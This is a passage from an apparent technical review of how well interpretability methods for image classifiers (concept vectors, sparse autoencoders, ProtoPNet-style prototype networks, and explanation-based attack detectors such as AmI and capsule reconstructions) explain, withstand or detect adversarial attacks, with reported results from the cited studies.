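The random images are a second weak point. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version of the method, in which the vector is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. Suppose the striped images average (3, 1). If the random images average (1, 1), the striped direction is (2, 0). If another set of random images averages (3, −1), the direction becomes (0, 2). For a class whose output rises with the first channel and falls with the second, stripes would count in favour of the class with the first set of random images and against it with the second.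 Schnoor and colleagues could choose the sign of such scores for three CIFAR-10 classes by adjusting the vector. They worked directly in latent space, so it remains unclear how much someone could change the scores just by selecting photographs.

These results matter for anyone who explains an attack by saying it made a photograph more "striped" inside the network. The same small set of example images may be used for thousands of such explanations, so corrupting that set would corrupt them all. Mikriukov and colleagues found their directions without using examples of a named concept, but the directions still depend on the layer, which the researchers chose partly by judging how the results looked, and on the decision to look for three directions.

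### Predicting failures from descriptions of neurons

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts errors that nobody has seen yet. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) tried to predict such errors for CLIP in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP is a widely used model that maps images and sentences into a shared space. It classifies a photograph by finding the sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", that is closest to it in that space.

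The researchers first had to work out what individual neurons do. Switching neurons off gives a misleading answer because other parts of the network compensate for the loss, so they computed what each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention layers. Each neuron's contribution was significant for less than 2% of images and could be approximated by a single direction in the shared space. Because the same space also represents sentences, the researchers could write each direction as a sum of a few words or phrases. The list for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Many neurons combined largely unrelated concepts.

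Such combinations suggest which images CLIP will misclassify. If the neurons that push an image towards "deer" also respond to certain unrelated things, CLIP might classify a picture of a dog surrounded by those things as a deer. Gandelsman and colleagues picked the 100 neurons that mattered most for a pair of classes and extracted the 25 most influential words. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined these words with the correct object, and an image generator drew the scenes. The researchers removed pictures that lacked the right object or contained the wrong one. The table shows how many images out of 100 CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes, averaged over three runs. The baselines used random neurons, the overall effects of switching neurons off, or words that CLIP places close to the wrong class.

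| Error | Words from neuron descriptions | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dog taken for a deer | 22.7 | 6.3 |
| Bird taken for a frog | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship taken for a car | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship taken for a truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse taken for a car | 5.3 | 2.8 |

The descriptions beat every baseline on all five tasks, although the results for birds and horses varied enough between runs to overlap with the best baseline. They evidently contain information about CLIP's weaknesses. Still, CLIP classified more than 90% of the images correctly in four of the five tasks, so the descriptions are more useful for suggesting possible errors than for predicting them.

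The generated images also differ from small, invisible perturbations because they mislead CLIP with objects that people can see. The experiment supports the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons, which is also where superposition theory starts, but it does not show that PGD exploits the same combinations.

### Thousands of features in place of three

Three directions are too few to describe everything a layer represents, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how these turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given image. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the few features that are active. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers interpret the feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

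Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 and counted the active features on 100,000 images per condition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by a PGD attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. The increase was smaller in earlier stages, such as from 73 to 101 in the second-to-last. These increases fit their theory that an attack nudges many overlapping features at once. So does their finding that, with the same number of features, autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks.

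FGSM raised the count in the last stage only from 126 to 128. If a successful attack had to switch on hundreds of extra features, FGSM should almost never work, but Gorton and Lewis do not report how often either attack changed the label. Another possible reason for the jump under PGD is that an autoencoder trained on clean images needs more features to rebuild any activations unlike those in its training data, whether or not an attack caused them.

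Before interpreting such features, Stevinson and colleagues checked whether the features captured the attack. They took 10,000 images that CLIP classified correctly, with a successfully attacked copy of each, and replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction had left out the attack, the correct labels would have returned. In three earlier layers, accuracy on the attacked images rose only from 0% to 1% or 2%, so the 49,152 features did carry the attack. In the last layer it rose to 11%, but the reconstruction also lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%, so the features of that layer miss something that CLIP uses. They treat this part of their work as preliminary and do not identify which features caused the errors.

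In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed the repair question more directly. They trained part of an autoencoder to represent named concepts, such as "beard", using labels and outlines supplied by other models. Then they attacked two networks with FGSM and measured how much the concept scores changed in each layer. They predicted that the layers with the largest changes were the weak points, and tested this by retraining one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

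The prediction held up fairly well. The layers were ranked by the change in their concept scores and by the accuracy gained from retraining them. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.79 and 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings) for the four combinations of network and dataset. In a vision transformer that classified faces, retraining the layer with the largest change raised accuracy under attack from 70% to 87%, while retraining the layer with the smallest change raised it only to 74%. The transformer is better evidence than the other network, a ResNet-18, because the ResNet's later layers have more parameters and might benefit more from retraining for that reason alone.

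The named concepts may not have been necessary, however, since measuring how far the raw activations moved in each layer might give the same ranking. Retraining all the layers together also worked better than retraining any single layer, reaching 93% on the faces. Ding and colleagues trained and tested only with FGSM, a weak attack, so the repaired networks might still fail against PGD.

Component-level explanations have had more practical success with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on an object. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows that writing "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP answer "tiger". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) traces the error to particular attention heads that process text. Adjusting the attention in these heads recovered up to 46.9 percentage points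 of accuracy under attack, with little loss on clean images, and the method worked on five sizes of CLIP. But a written word is visible, has a clear meaning and apparently passes through a few specialised heads. PGD perturbations lack these properties, so it would be optimistic to expect an equally short list of causes for them.

### Interference between classes

Stevinson and colleagues also studied the one place in an ordinary network where the directions need no discovery. The last layer has one direction w_c for each class c, and the score of a class is the match between the activations and its direction. The most efficient way to turn class s into class t is to move the activations along w_t − w_s. Any other class c then changes by

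w_c · (w_t − w_s),

which depends only on the network's weights, so one can calculate it before attacking any image.

In a two-dimensional case, suppose class 1 points right, (1, 0), and class 2 points up, (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activations along (−1, 1). If a third class points to the upper right, (0.7, 0.7), its score does not change. If it points to the lower right, (0.7, −0.7), its score falls by 1.4. In one reported example, an attack that changed an image's classification from truck to car also lowered its horse score and raised its ship score, as the calculation had predicted.

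In the experiment described earlier, the predictions were accurate only in a heavily compressed network that often misclassified clean images. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50. Compressed to two dimensions, it still classified 94.5% of clean images correctly, and the correlation between predicted and real side effects was 0.80, compared with 0.33 at ten dimensions. Poor accuracy therefore does not explain the earlier result. The compression also does not have to be deliberate. When they increased weight decay, a standard setting that keeps a network's weights small, an uncompressed transformer used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

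The theory could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. In small artificial models, strong correlations in the training data made every copy arrange its classes the same way, and 98% of attacks on one copy worked on another. Without correlations, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. This may not hold for the best classifiers. Training that started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images gave close to 100% accuracy, and the classes spread out evenly in an order that changed from run to run.

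Their own results suggest a limit to this account. As the transformer for CIFAR-10 went from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but adversarial accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. It should have risen much more if overlap in the last layer were the main reason attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably cite these figures to show that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The figures also imply that overlap between classes in the last layer explains an attack's side effects much better than its success. Attacks may succeed because of overlap in earlier layers, where nobody knows the right directions in advance, or for some other reason.

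### Components found afterwards and components built in

Unlike the components of a part-based classifier, which account for the whole change in the scores, components found after training always leave something out. Three NMF directions cover only part of a perturbation, and even an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by 14 points when used in the last layer. If an attack works partly through what the components leave out, an explanation based on them will miss that part of the attack.

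A discovered component can also be a good label for some evidence even if the network does not rely on that component. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a case in a classifier of aircraft photographs. Blurring the regions where selected features were active weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. The network presumably stores the same evidence in several places. In a CBC, setting a detection to zero always has exactly the effect the formula gives, because the head computes its answer only from the detections.

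After training, researchers can look for components in any layer of any network, including accurate ones that nobody designed to be readable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces the connections between components across the layers of vision transformers and finds the ones responsible for typographic attacks. Built-in components usually exist only just before the decision, so they give no information about the earlier layers in which the faint mark on the handwritten 4 grew into a top stroke.

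The second approach could therefore be applied to the feature extractor of the first. One could factorise the latent perturbations in a layer of a CBC's extractor, move a clean 4 along each direction, and record which directions raise the top-stroke detection. The head's formula would then give the exact effect on the scores for 4 and 9. None of these studies tried this. It would be easiest on MNIST, where the extractor has only two layers and people can recognise the components.

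## Bird classifiers whose part-by-part explanations were misled

An attacker can mislead a classifier's users without changing the label. In the knee X-ray described earlier, the severity grade stayed correct while false bone spurs appeared among the attributes. Classifiers with unnamed parts have the same weakness, and it is harder to notice because no annotation records whether a detected part is really in the picture. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in ProtoPNet, which identifies bird species and explains its decisions with pairs of matching pictures. If invisible noise can move or create such a match, comparing the matches before and after an attack may give a wrong account of what happened.

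### A sparrow's head as a reason

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to imitate how a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing to the head or the wing bars and comparing them with typical examples. Its feature extractor turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, and every prototype is a list of the same length. For a prototype p and the list z at one position, the similarity is

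s = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists in latent space and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The closer the lists, the higher the score. The network keeps each prototype's highest score on the grid, multiplies it by a weight for each species and adds up the results. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others.

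In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of another clay-colored sparrow but only 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

A step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a piece of that photograph. A user can look at this piece next to the part of the new image that it matched. Chen and colleagues stress that such explanations are "actually used during classification", unlike those that other methods construct afterwards.

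Changing the similarity scores changes the network's answer. But the network compares lists of numbers, while the user sees two pictures, which do not show whether colour, shape, texture or something else made the lists similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method meant to narrow this gap by explaining the learned prototypes further.

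### What a pair of pictures assumes

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, spelled out the assumption behind these explanations, which is that two patches are similar in the network's latent space exactly when they look similar to a person. Showing someone two patches explains the network's decision only if that person sees the same likeness that the network responded to. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the latent numbers, which the pictures were supposed to make unnecessary.

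Taken literally, the assumption is too strict, because even two birdwatchers will disagree about some patches. Rare exceptions would do little harm. The important questions are how easily someone can cause a failure and whether failures also occur without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues tested each half of the assumption with one experiment.

### A head on the stomach

For the first experiment, they trained three ProtoPNets on the CUB bird photographs, each with a different feature extractor. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched sensibly, such as a head with a head. Then they ran PGD with an unusual goal, which was to maximise

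(average similarity at a chosen wrong place) − (average similarity at the original place).

The attack added noise only to the patches that mattered for these similarities, within the usual limit of 8/255. In the best-known example, the prototype of a head then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received. The photograph looked unchanged, and the network still named the right species.

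The label survived partly because Hoffmann and colleagues considered only photographs that the network classified correctly before and after the attack. Max pooling also makes the label easy to preserve, because the final layer receives only each prototype's highest score. Suppose the head prototype scores 3.5 on the bird's head and 1.0 on its stomach, and the attack changes these scores to 1.2 and 4.2. The final layer now receives 4.2 instead of 3.5, which is stronger evidence for the correct species, even though the explanation now matches the head prototype to the bird's stomach.

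To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five then had a higher similarity elsewhere in the photograph.

| Feature extractor and training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
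| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The last column shows that the positions of the matches in an ordinary ProtoPNet have almost no protection. It doesn't measure how often a match moves from, say, the head to the stomach, because the criterion is met when just one match in five moves, even if the new place is right next to the old one.

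Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds, although it teaches a network to preserve its label, not the locations of its prototype matches. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 percentage points, and the attack could still move a match in roughly three out of ten photographs.

### Species recognised by file compression

In the second experiment, which required no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and used JPEG compression to reduce all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding detail, and it leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. Similar differences between species could arise by accident if their photographs came from different sources.

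They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and fed in the uncompressed originals. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but the similarity to that prototype fell sharply. In the examples they plotted, the prototypes that matched best with compression were often no longer the best without it, so a user would have seen different reasons for what looks like the same picture.

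The accuracies show how much the networks relied on compression. The last two columns are for networks trained with a repair that gave every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species.

| Feature extractor | Test images compressed as in training | Original test images | With repair: compressed | With repair: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
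| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The two test sets differ only in the 100 compressed species, so those species account for the whole drop. If they supply about half the test images, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The compression artefacts also helped the networks, which were more accurate when the artefacts were present than the ordinary ProtoPNets were in the first experiment. A network that can tell compressed from uncompressed photographs has only half as many species to choose from. Compression had become what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature.

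The repair removed most of the dependence on compression and reduced accuracy only slightly compared with an ordinary ProtoPNet. It also made the similarity scores much less erratic, though not fully stable. But a developer would only think of this repair after learning that compression mattered, and the explanations gave no sign of that, since they only showed parts of birds next to parts of other birds.

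### A 2 that looked most like a 0

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had found a related problem with handwritten digits. One of their targets was PrototypeDL, a forerunner of ProtoPNet that compares the whole image, rather than its parts, with stored digits. They used PGD to push an image away from the prototypes of its own class and towards the others, while penalizing changes to the label. The L∞ limit was 0.3, almost ten times the one used on the birds.

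A clean image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from its nearest prototype, which was also a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, but its explanation would show a user that the image most resembled a 0.

On the clean image, the distances to the 15 prototypes ranged from 0.23 to 2.34, and both prototypes of a 2 stood out as close. On the attacked image, the distances ranged only from 0.94 to 1.63. The image had moved away from everything it used to resemble without moving close to a 0, which was only the nearest of 15 poor matches. An explanation that shows only the nearest prototype hides this, but including the distance would at least warn the user that nothing matched well.

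The label could stay at 2 because the final layer weighs all 15 distances, so the nearest prototype need not decide the class. PIP-Net's weights have the same effect.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a second design, whose creators had added a training term to keep the weights stable when the image changes slightly. The weights stayed fairly stable, but the attack still worked because it changed the concept values that the weights multiply, until those for a 9 resembled those for a 2. PrototypeDL's explanations also failed, even though its weights are constants. Both designs failed because the stage that turns pixels into concepts had no protection.

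### Wrong detections and hidden causes

These failures differ in how much a user can still learn from the explanation. When the head prototype matched the stomach, the explanation accurately showed a wrong detection. The numbers at the stomach were close to those of the stored head, and that score counted towards the species. A user who sees the match can tell which detector failed and where, which is useful when investigating an attack.

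In the compression experiment, the explanation reflected the scores just as accurately but did not show what caused them. A user might see a wing matched with a wing, for example, and conclude that the wing decided the answer, when much of the similarity came from compression artefacts. Because the match looks right, the user would have no reason to investigate and might try to fix a later error by collecting more photographs of wings.

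Exposing a hidden cause requires changing the suspected cause while leaving the part in place, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they swapped compressed photographs for originals, rather than looking at more explanations of the same kind. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) use a more general check, adding noise everywhere except in the region that the explanation highlights. If that region contains everything the prototype responds to, the prototype's score should hardly change. The highlighted regions were most reliable for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider areas than the highlights showed. This check can reveal a cause outside the highlighted region but not one inside it, so it may miss the effect of compression artefacts, which are spread over the whole image.

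### Bird species identified with car parts

The projection step links each prototype to a picture. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much the picture matters by projecting a bird classifier's prototypes onto photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, a more recent relative of ProtoPNet that uses a vision transformer to extract features. After ordinary training, they replaced each prototype with its closest match among pieces of cars and then fine-tuned the network. In a milder variant, they used birds from 13 species that are not in the CUB collection instead of cars. The table gives the accuracy on CUB.

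| Vision transformer | Prototypes from CUB birds | From other bird species | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

For the best network, pieces of cars worked as well as pieces of unfamiliar birds, but its explanations are absurd. In another network, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

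One plausible explanation is that the prototypes work as reference points. The DeiT-Small network had 2,000 of them, and a patch's distances from 2,000 different points in latent space reveal a lot about the patch, whatever the points depict. The final layer can then learn which combinations of distances indicate which species. On this view, the network can classify well even when the pictures attached to its prototypes are wrong. The choice of points still matters. When Baniecki and Biecek trained with car prototypes without first searching for close matches, accuracy was only 69% to 77%.

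Some of the car matches also make sense. Blue feathers matched blue bodywork, and black wings matched black car doors. So latent similarity follows colour to some extent, which a person can understand, even if such a match is a poor reason for naming a species.

The manipulation requires control over the model, so someone who can only alter an image could not carry it out. Any user would also notice the cars. The unfamiliar birds are more worrying, because few people would notice that a small patch of brown feathers comes from a species the classifier does not cover. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to visual confirmation bias, in which people shown two patches as a match look for a resemblance and usually find one. They also showed that someone who controls the training can plant a hidden trigger that changes the classifier's answer while the explanation conceals the change.

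They recommend considering concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters, because nobody can replace a labelled attribute with a picture of something else, and if the model takes a shortcut through an attribute, that attribute is at least named. This would prevent the car manipulation. An attacker could still make the model predict the wrong attributes, as in the knee X-ray, but a person could check "bone spur" against the picture more easily than an unnamed similarity.

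### How much of such a network people can understand

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution in light of these failures, but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry more about medical images than about birds. Anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not a head, but doctors might hope to learn something new from the network's reasons and could not easily tell a sensible match from a false one.

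Baniecki and Biecek call prototype networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They see prototypes as another tool for examining a network after training, and argue that having prototypes doesn't make a network more trustworthy than an ordinary one. They add that believing a network is interpretable can create a false sense of security.

Saralajew and colleagues, who design such networks, take a position in between. They count a model as interpretable if people can understand its behaviour and predictions. A network without a feature extractor can meet this standard, because its prototypes are images and a known formula compares them with the input. A network with a deep feature extractor is at best "partially interpretable", and only if its classification head is well designed.

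Their position fits the experiments best. None of the attacks showed that the scores in an explanation differed from the scores the network used, so the last step can still be inspected. When an attack changes the label, one can still work out which detections made the correct class lose its lead. The failures all occur in the step before, where a person has to judge from a picture what a detection means. Baniecki and Biecek are right that this earlier step is the one most users care about, and "partially interpretable" may reassure those users more than it should.

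### Six prototypes on one wing

Designs since ProtoPNet (2018) might have narrowed the gap between latent and human similarity, but the problem is still open. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists the number and quality of prototypes among the field's main challenges, along with concerns that keep such models out of practical use.

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool on 22 measures, using the same type of feature extractor for each. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most distinct and the most stable under mild changes in brightness, colour, noise and compression. It also had far fewer of them active at once. On a typical CUB photograph, 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest score, compared with about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000. Showing only ProtoPNet's five best matches therefore leaves out most of what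 the network detected.

But the prototypes of all three networks tended to cover several parts of the bird. The 93% agreement reported earlier for PIP-Net's prototypes seems to conflict with this because it covers only the ten closest images for each prototype, while Schlinge and colleagues looked at the whole test set. A prototype can stand for "beak" in its ten best matches and for several other things elsewhere. The whole test set is more relevant to explaining attacks, since an attacker can choose any image. Schlinge and colleagues' networks were less accurate than the original versions, partly because they used a coarser grid for PIP-Net, so the comparison may understate what PIP-Net can do.

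Another common fault is that prototypes of the same species duplicate each other. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet learned for a species responded to almost the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten responded to the background. A list of ten matches may thus look like ten pieces of evidence when it contains only two or three.

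Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, call this prototype collapse and explain it by a known effect of training. Late in training, the network's internal numbers for images of the same class tend to shrink towards their average, which helps it separate the classes. Suppose the patches for a bird's head, wing and tail are first represented by (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If all three end up close to their average of (1, 1), the prototypes of that species will gather there too, and any prototype can match any part.

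If this account is right, it may also help explain why Hoffmann and colleagues could so easily shift a head prototype's match to the stomach. When the features of the head and stomach patches are already close together, a small change to the image is enough to change which patch is nearest to the prototype. One test would be to measure the distance between the two patches before the attack and check whether it predicts the attack's success.

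Jia and colleagues prevent the collapse by keeping each species' prototypes at right angles to one another in latent space, so that no two can coincide. Prototypes at right angles can still respond to the same part of a bird, so the method also penalises responses that spread across the image or overlap. The table gives their results on CUB. Consistency measures whether a prototype marks the same annotated part in different images, and stability measures whether it still marks that part after a perturbation. Both scores are out of 100.

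| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 56.0 | 42.0 |
| CBC | 86.0% | 69.0 | 46.8 |
| Right-angle prototypes | 88.4% | 76.8 | 49.2 |

Without the right-angle constraint, consistency fell to 65.0 and accuracy to 85.2%, so preventing collapse did not reduce accuracy. Fifty people who compared the explanations preferred the new ones to ProtoPNet's. But stability, the property that matters most under attack, improved much less than consistency. The bird photographs may be part of the reason, because the same method scored 76.4 for stability on cars.

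As another remedy, Lin and Wright gave each prototype of a species its own attention head, a unit that combines information from different places in the image, and trained the network to rely less on the background. Coverage, which measures how well the prototypes line up with annotated parts, rose from 0.443 for ProtoPNet to 0.596 for their network. Diversity, which measures how little the prototypes overlap and how evenly they spread over the parts, rose from 0.152 to 0.427, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. PixPNet, another network in their comparison, had the highest diversity, at 0.450, but a coverage of only 0.250, which suggests that prototypes can be distinct without being meaningful.

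The newest design learns its parts without class labels, which avoids the pressure that Jia and colleagues blame for the collapse. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large vision network trained without labels and leaves it unchanged. It assigns every position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 part concepts, with at most 16 in any image, and separately records what each part looks like, such as the type of wheel. A classifier that used only this description reached 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% with the network's original output. The concepts were also more consistent across images than those of a method that relies on language, and a user study supported this.

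The effect of an attack on such a system would be simple to record as a list of positions that switched from one concept to another. But the system assigns each position to the concept with the nearest prototype, so a position almost halfway between two concepts could switch after a very small change. It would also be harder than in a CBC to tell which switches changed the answer, because a small transformer combines the concepts before the final classification, so the change in a class score doesn't divide neatly among the parts.

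## Explanations as attack detectors

The attacks on bird classifiers corrupted the explanation without changing the label. Attackers more often want to change the label, and researchers have hoped that the explanation would then reveal the attack. An attacked image of a 4 still has the shape of a 4 when the network classifies it as a 9. If the evidence for that label differs from the evidence for an ordinary 9, a program could detect the difference and reject the image.

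Liu and colleagues distinguish such detectors from robust classifiers, which have to label attacked images correctly. A detector only has to decide whether to trust the label, which is usually easier. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a clean image. Its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a detector that rejects every image catches every attack.

### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

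Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built AmI, an attack detector for the face-recognition network VGG-Face. They assumed that the network identifies the person in a clean photograph mainly from attributes that people can see, such as the eyes and nose. An attack barely changes the eyes and nose, so the wrong name must come from something else.

They looked for the neurons that respond to each attribute by editing photographs. For the nose, the procedure was:

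1. Paste other people's noses onto one face, and keep the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer.
2. Paste the first person's nose onto other faces, and keep the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median.
3. Call the neurons that pass both tests the witnesses for the nose.

Ten photographs were enough to choose the witness neurons. No layer had more than 19 of them for any attribute, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons per layer.

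AmI then runs a second copy of the network, in which it strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons that are unusually active. The activation v of a witness becomes

v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β · σ))) · v,

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer and β is a setting, normally 60. A lower β strengthens the witnesses more. For a witness two standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies the activation by 1.18 if β is 60 and by 1.48 if β is 5. AmI flags a photograph if the two copies name different people.

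Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked photographs for each. It caught 94% of them on average and raised false alarms on 9.91% of clean photographs. An earlier detector, feature squeezing, compares the network's predictions before and after smoothing the image or reducing its colours. It caught 55% and raised false alarms on 23.32%.

Their additional tests make it doubtful that the attributes exposed the attacks. When they left out all the witnesses for the nose, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose to 27.41%. Strengthening the witnesses alone caught at most 19% of attacks that pasted a patch onto the photograph, while weakening the other neurons alone caught at least 94%. The witnesses may have mainly kept the second copy accurate on clean photographs, while weakening the other neurons changed its predictions on attacked ones. Repeating the test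 with randomly chosen neurons as witnesses would show how much the link to eyes and noses contributed.

### Twenty-five attempts

The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is one word, "No." Without designing an attack against AmI, Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and altered a photograph until the original network assigned it to that identity with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's second copy of the network happened to give the same identity, and started again if it did not.

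This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate fell to 0%, below its false-alarm rate on clean photographs. The perturbations stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Tao and colleagues' paper did not give a limit, but they had told Carlini privately that they had 0.01 in mind.

The 94% and 0% figures are compatible. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would still catch about 97% of single attempts. But an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If a detector catches 94% of attempts, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes.

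Carlini calls his attack "defense-oblivious" because he made the images without using AmI. But his retries depended on AmI's output, so an attacker who could not run the detector and had only one attempt would probably be caught. He expected an adaptive attack aimed at both copies of the network at once to succeed just as often with far less computation.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later ran the published code and could not reproduce the original detection rates with β set to 60. They could match each rate only by choosing a different β for almost every attack.

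| Attack | Detected, original paper | Detected, re-test with β = 60 | β that matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Printed glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Printed glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender does not know which attack to expect and so cannot choose β to suit it. Ma and Ye also tried a β of 5 on 6,705 images made with Carlini's code. AmI flagged all 1,320 that fooled the network, including three it had missed with β at 60, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the network had identified correctly. Its results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

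Like AmI, a detector from 2019 failed against a later attack, which cut its detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to less than 2%. A useful test therefore needs stated limits on the attacker, an attack designed to evade the detector, and detection and false-alarm rates measured at the same setting. The false-alarm rate matters more when attacks are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 9.91% produces about 99 false alarms for each real attack, even if the detector catches every attack.

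### Redrawing the image from the winning class

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) attacked their own detector in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. They used a capsule network, which groups neurons into small sets called capsules. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list indicates whether something is present and what it looks like, for example its slant or thickness. The last layer has one capsule for each class.

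A second network learns to redraw the input from the numbers of the winning capsule alone, with those of all the other capsules set to zero. If r(x) is the redrawn picture, the detector flags an image when

‖r(x) − x‖ > θ,

where the left side is the L2 distance between the two pictures. Qin and colleagues set the threshold θ so that 5% of clean images exceeded it. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the capsule for 9 should produce a picture of a 9, which will not match the image well.

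Qin and colleagues measured how often an attack both changed the label and passed the detector. This is more informative than the share of attacks detected, because an attack that fails to fool the classifier does not need detecting. On MNIST, targeted PGD fooled the capsule network 86% of the time, and the detector caught every one of these images. The detector worked less well on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers. There, 90% of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled the classifier and passed the detector, even though they were not designed to evade it. Qin and colleagues blame the L2 distance, which poorly measures how similar two colour photographs look.

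Their adaptive attack alternates between steps that move the image towards the wrong class and steps that reduce the distance between the image and its redrawn version. The table gives the results for targeted attacks on the capsule network.

| Dataset | PGD: wrong label | PGD: wrong label and undetected | Adaptive: wrong label | Adaptive: wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
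| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 55% | 10% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| SVHN | 84% | 46% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

On MNIST, the detector still made attacks harder. The adaptive attack fooled the classifier less often than PGD did, and only a third of attempts met all of the attacker's goals. On SVHN, the detector gave almost no protection. Ordinary convolutional networks with the same kind of detector did worse, with at least 68% of adaptive attacks passing on MNIST.

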